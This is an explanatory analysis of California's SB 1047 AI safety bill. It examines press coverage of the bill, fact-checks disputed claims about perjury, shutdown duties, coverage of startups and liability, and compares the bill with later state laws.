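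Martin Casado, another partner at the firm, dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing", according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the changes with making the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

### How readers received the articles

The people who recommended Piper's work were mostly on her side of the debate. Aaronson listed the two Vox articles alongside Mowshowitz's writing in support of the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that lobbies for strict AI regulation, shared her interview with Wiener. CJR was more neutral. It used her comparison of cars and search engines to introduce the question of who should be liable, then quoted an AI company's chief executive who thought the bill was confused.

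The most direct challenge to Piper's reporting came from anormative, a user on the Effective Altruism Forum, who questioned a sentence in her explainer that made the critical harm thresholds sound like a minimum for liability. Anormative gave the example of a single death caused by a self-driving car. Another user, who had read the bill three or four times, replied that anormative had misunderstood it, but later admitted that the text was confusing. Anormative was right that the penalty clause had no such minimum.

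Critics of the bill's links to effective altruism focused on its sponsors. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded to a list of supporting organisations with "EA just doing EA things". In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. He argued that the movement had long influenced Wiener, partly through their shared interest in housing policy. Ball did not mention Piper or Vox. Rinehart criticised two writers who supported the bill, Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, as naive about the law, but did not mention Piper either.

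Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* comes closer to criticizing journalists like Piper. It faults news outlets for repeating warnings about AI without explaining the role of effective altruism and the related rationalist movement. But it quotes Piper only on how the two movements overlap, and does not discuss her articles on SB 1047. There appears to be no published criticism of those articles over Future Perfect's funding or its links to effective altruism.

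Freethink recommends asking who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. Vox was open about at least the ideas, describing Future Perfect as "effective-altruism-inspired" on its author page, *Kelsey Piper*. That background may help explain why Piper took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, but it has no bearing on whether she described the bill accurately.

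## Which claims about the bill's burdens hold up

Legislators rewrote SB 1047 in June 2024 and again in August, so the accuracy of a claim about it depends partly on when it was made. On the five most disputed claims, opponents were wrong about jail, out of date about federal guidance, partly right about the shutdown duty, mostly wrong about startups, and right that the bill would have created new liability. The liability finding weakens Piper's case, which relied heavily on the idea that existing law already held developers responsible.

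### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator wrote in its June letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Piper, Samuel and Matthews listed claims about perjury among the false statements that had fuelled the uproar.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reproduces the bill's wording as of that month. That version required a senior executive to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent them.

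According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), perjury in California requires a person to willfully state that something is true while knowing it is false. If an executive certifies that tests found no sign that a model could help attack a power grid, and someone uses it in such an attack a year later, the executive has not committed perjury by being mistaken. It would be perjury if the executive had signed after seeing a test in which the model planned such an attack.

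Wiener made the same argument in his July letter. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer conceded in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's reply of 2 August, that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He still objected that executives would have to swear to vague judgements about risk and might face prosecution for leaving out some unlikely disaster. But leaving out a risk that one honestly considers negligible is not a knowing lie. His prediction that executives' lawyers would list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less useful, is plausible.

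The jail claim was therefore false, although executives could face criminal punishment under the bill if they lied. Developers had more reason to worry about an earlier draft, which offered a "limited duty exemption" to a developer that certified, under penalty of perjury and before training, why it believed a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee also found the rule confusing and removed the exemption. Even that draft protected developers who made a mistake in good faith, provided they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

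In August, Wiener removed the perjury penalty. Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply instead.

### Federal guidance that did not exist

On 7 August, Representative Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill required firms "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, repeated the claim two days later. A group of House Democrats also repeated it, according to *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal from the bill's supporters.

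An earlier version of the bill had required something close to this. Under the text at the start of June, developers had to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from NIST and the proposed Frontier Model Division as well as industry best practices. The privacy committee deleted that duty, and CalMatters' transcript of the June hearing shows Wiener accepting the committee's amendments. After that, developers only had to "consider" applicable guidance, so Lofgren's description was about seven weeks out of date.

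Her claim that the guidance did not exist was closer to the truth. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) acknowledged that NIST had not issued final guidance on testing, but pointed to a detailed July draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. He also cited another NIST document from that month on generative AI risks, which he said recommended testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers therefore had some guidance to consider, though much of it was provisional.

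Piper and her colleagues were therefore right to call the claim false. But Lofgren also made a better argument, which did not depend on the word "adhere". She wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, and that no standardised evaluations let a developer determine with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm. Wiener answered that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. That is a reason to act despite the problem, but it does not solve it.

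Lofgren's complaint fits one part of the final bill better than it fitted the text she criticised. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) required developers to hire auditors from 1 January 2026 but gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for those auditors. Unless the agency finished early, the first audits would have taken place before the rules existed.

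### The "kill switch" and open-weight models

Opponents argued that the bill's full shutdown requirement would end open-weight releases, because no developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener told Piper that the mid-year amendments had dealt with this, and he wrote in his July letter that they made the limit on the requirement "crystal clear".

The June text of SB 1047 defined full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The condition of control applied only to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down any covered model, wherever it was running.

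Wiener still had the better reading. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy of Llama on a stranger's server would have been a derivative that Meta did not control. But seeing this required combining two definitions, and Brookings judged the text ambiguous. Brookings also noted that earlier versions had unambiguously required control, so the June rewrite introduced some of the confusion it was meant to remove. The August amendments added the missing language about control for the covered model itself.

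Lofgren also objected that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". Companies that rent access to a model on the developer's servers already take that risk. Under the final text, a company running its own copy would not have faced that risk from the developer, although the bill also required cloud providers to be able to shut down the computing resources of their largest customers.

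The shutdown duty would not have ended open-weight releases. The duty to take reasonable care before release was a more serious obstacle, and even people who favoured the bill had doubts about it. The privacy committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous" but wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the threshold. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had said that about 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the training data. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

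Both Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. This shows that legal uncertainty can stop a release, but not that SB 1047 would have stopped one. Wiener's account of the bill's reach also implies that Meta could not have escaped it just by keeping a model out of California.

### Would startups have had to comply?

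Wiener, Piper and Brookings all said the bill left startups alone. Andreessen Horowitz said it applied to startups, and a coalition wrote in a letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), that the bill's impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'". Three imaginary companies illustrate how the thresholds would have worked.

The first developer spends $20 million on computing to train a new model. The bill would not have covered the model, however many operations the training used, because the computing had to cost more than $100 million.

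If a company spent $120 million on computing to train a model, the bill would have covered that model if training took more than 10^26 operations. This was true even if the company was a year old and had no revenue, because the bill had no exemption for startups as such. Wiener's statement that startups "aren't covered" was therefore shorthand for saying that hardly any startup could afford such a model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several of its startups had raised well over $100 million to fund training. But the bill's threshold depended on what a company spent on computing for a single model, not on how much it raised from investors.

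The third company spends $12 million modifying somebody else's covered model. That is above the $10 million minimum in the final text, but the company also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations to become a developer. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then $1 buys 10^18 operations and the company's $12 million buys

12,000,000 × 10^18 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is less than half the threshold. The company would have had no developer's duties, and responsibility for its version would have stayed with whoever trained the original.

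The bill would have covered this third company only if the price of computing fell sharply, to 40 cents or less per 10^18 operations. At that price, a company could train a new model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for about $40 million and have no duties under the bill, while the company that spent $12 million on modifications would have had all of them. State officials could have fixed this by raising the computing threshold for modifications.

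Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm confused derivatives, which could include any modified copy, with developers, who bore the bill's duties. Changing a model slightly did not make someone a developer. The firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and Wiener added one two weeks after its letter.

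The firm made another mistake when it said that at least three existing models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and probably GPT-4, already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. The companies had trained these models from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied, and according to Wiener no publicly released model had reached it.

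Very few startups would have had direct duties under the bill. The coalition's broader point about independent labs and academics who use other people's models is harder to dismiss, because it depended on whether large developers would keep releasing those models.

### Did existing law already go further?

When Piper made the comparison with carmakers and remarked on misunderstandings of tort law, she assumed that a careless AI developer could already expect to lose in court. Wiener went further in his July letter, writing that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer and that SB 1047's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law".

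He was right that tort law lets any injured person sue over a model of any size. Brookings likewise wrote that tort law already required developers to take reasonable care and that the bill largely clarified what this meant. But it cited no court decision holding a developer liable for a catastrophe that someone else caused with the developer's model. A victim would have had to persuade a court that the developer was responsible even though a criminal had chosen to misuse the model.

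Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most software use. It quoted a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, on negligence claims for "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss without physical injury or property damage. This does limit liability when a business sues its software supplier over lost profits, but it gives a developer much less protection against the families of people killed in an attack, because they signed no contract with the developer and their loss is not purely economic.

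The firm had a stronger argument about what SB 1047 would have added. If a developer spent $120 million on computing, wrote no safety protocol and harmed nobody, there would be no victim to sue it under tort law. The July text would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty of up to $12 million, but under the final text the Attorney General would usually have had to ask for a court order instead. Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so the Attorney General would have needed a serious case.

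Wiener himself got this wrong in his letter to the two firms. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. At the time, the bill allowed civil penalties before any harm occurred, and even the final version did not require a catastrophe.

The bill also left existing liability in place. The California Legislature wrote that the bill's duties were "cumulative with any other duties", so the Attorney General could have sued a developer under SB 1047 and injured people could have sued it under tort law. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability under it onto users, and courts could have disregarded a corporate structure that a company had unreasonably set up to avoid liability.

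Piper had good reason to say that responsibility for carelessness was not a new idea. But that does not show that SB 1047 created little new liability, because a law can be narrower than tort law and still add to it.

### How fair was "fairly little"?

The joint Vox article concluded that the law would do "fairly little", but its list of the bill's contents left out several duties that bear on that conclusion. Much of a developer's work under the bill would have been recurring. A developer would have had to publish a new copy of its protocol within 30 days of any material change, and keep the protocol and its test records for as long as the model was available plus five years. It would also have had to keep internal whistleblower complaints for at least seven years and share them every quarter with directors whom the complaints did not implicate. These duties were in addition to the yearly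 audit, review and statement of compliance.

A company able to spend $100 million on one training run could have afforded the paperwork. If it cost $3 million a year, for example, that would be 3 percent of the cost of the cheapest run the bill covered. "Fairly little" is a reasonable description of that expense but a poor one of the state's new powers, since a court could have blocked the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A delay of several months could have cost a developer far more than an audit.

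### What the polls measured

Public support is weak evidence about compliance costs, but both sides wanted to know whether the bill was popular. The poll Piper cited in July found 77 percent of Californians in favour. Another poll, which supporters and an opponent of the bill designed together, found 54 percent in favour and 28 percent against. That is still a clear majority, and about two-thirds of those who took a side. But the 23-point drop in support between the polls suggests that the answers depended heavily on how pollsters described a bill that few respondents can have read. The joint poll is better evidence because neither side controlled the wording alone.

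The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, also polled people on whether they would blame Newsom for a future AI disaster if he vetoed the bill. The answers may have given him some idea of his political risk. But because respondents had to imagine the disaster first, their answers are weak evidence of whether they thought this bill would prevent one.

### The laws that came later

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have. Anthropic and OpenAI still release their most advanced models from San Francisco under the new law. This counts against the prediction that any safety law of this kind would drive developers out of California, and suggests that those three duties were bearable.

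SB 53 is much weaker evidence about the parts of SB 1047 that worried critics most. Companies' experience of publishing a framework cannot show how Meta's lawyers would have reacted to a ban on unreasonably risky releases, or to responsibility for copies that strangers had modified. It also cannot show what mandatory audits would have cost. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours.

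A narrower law can miss a serious event. Pho reported that SB 53, for example, did not cover the 2026 hack involving OpenAI. But SB 1047 might have missed the hack too, because OpenAI would have had to report it only if it involved a covered model and had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same 72-hour deadline as SB 1047. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not cover a young company that had spent $120 million on training but had few customers. Illinois has passed the law closest to SB 1047's audit requirement. It will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which should provide the first direct evidence of what SB 1047's audits would have cost.
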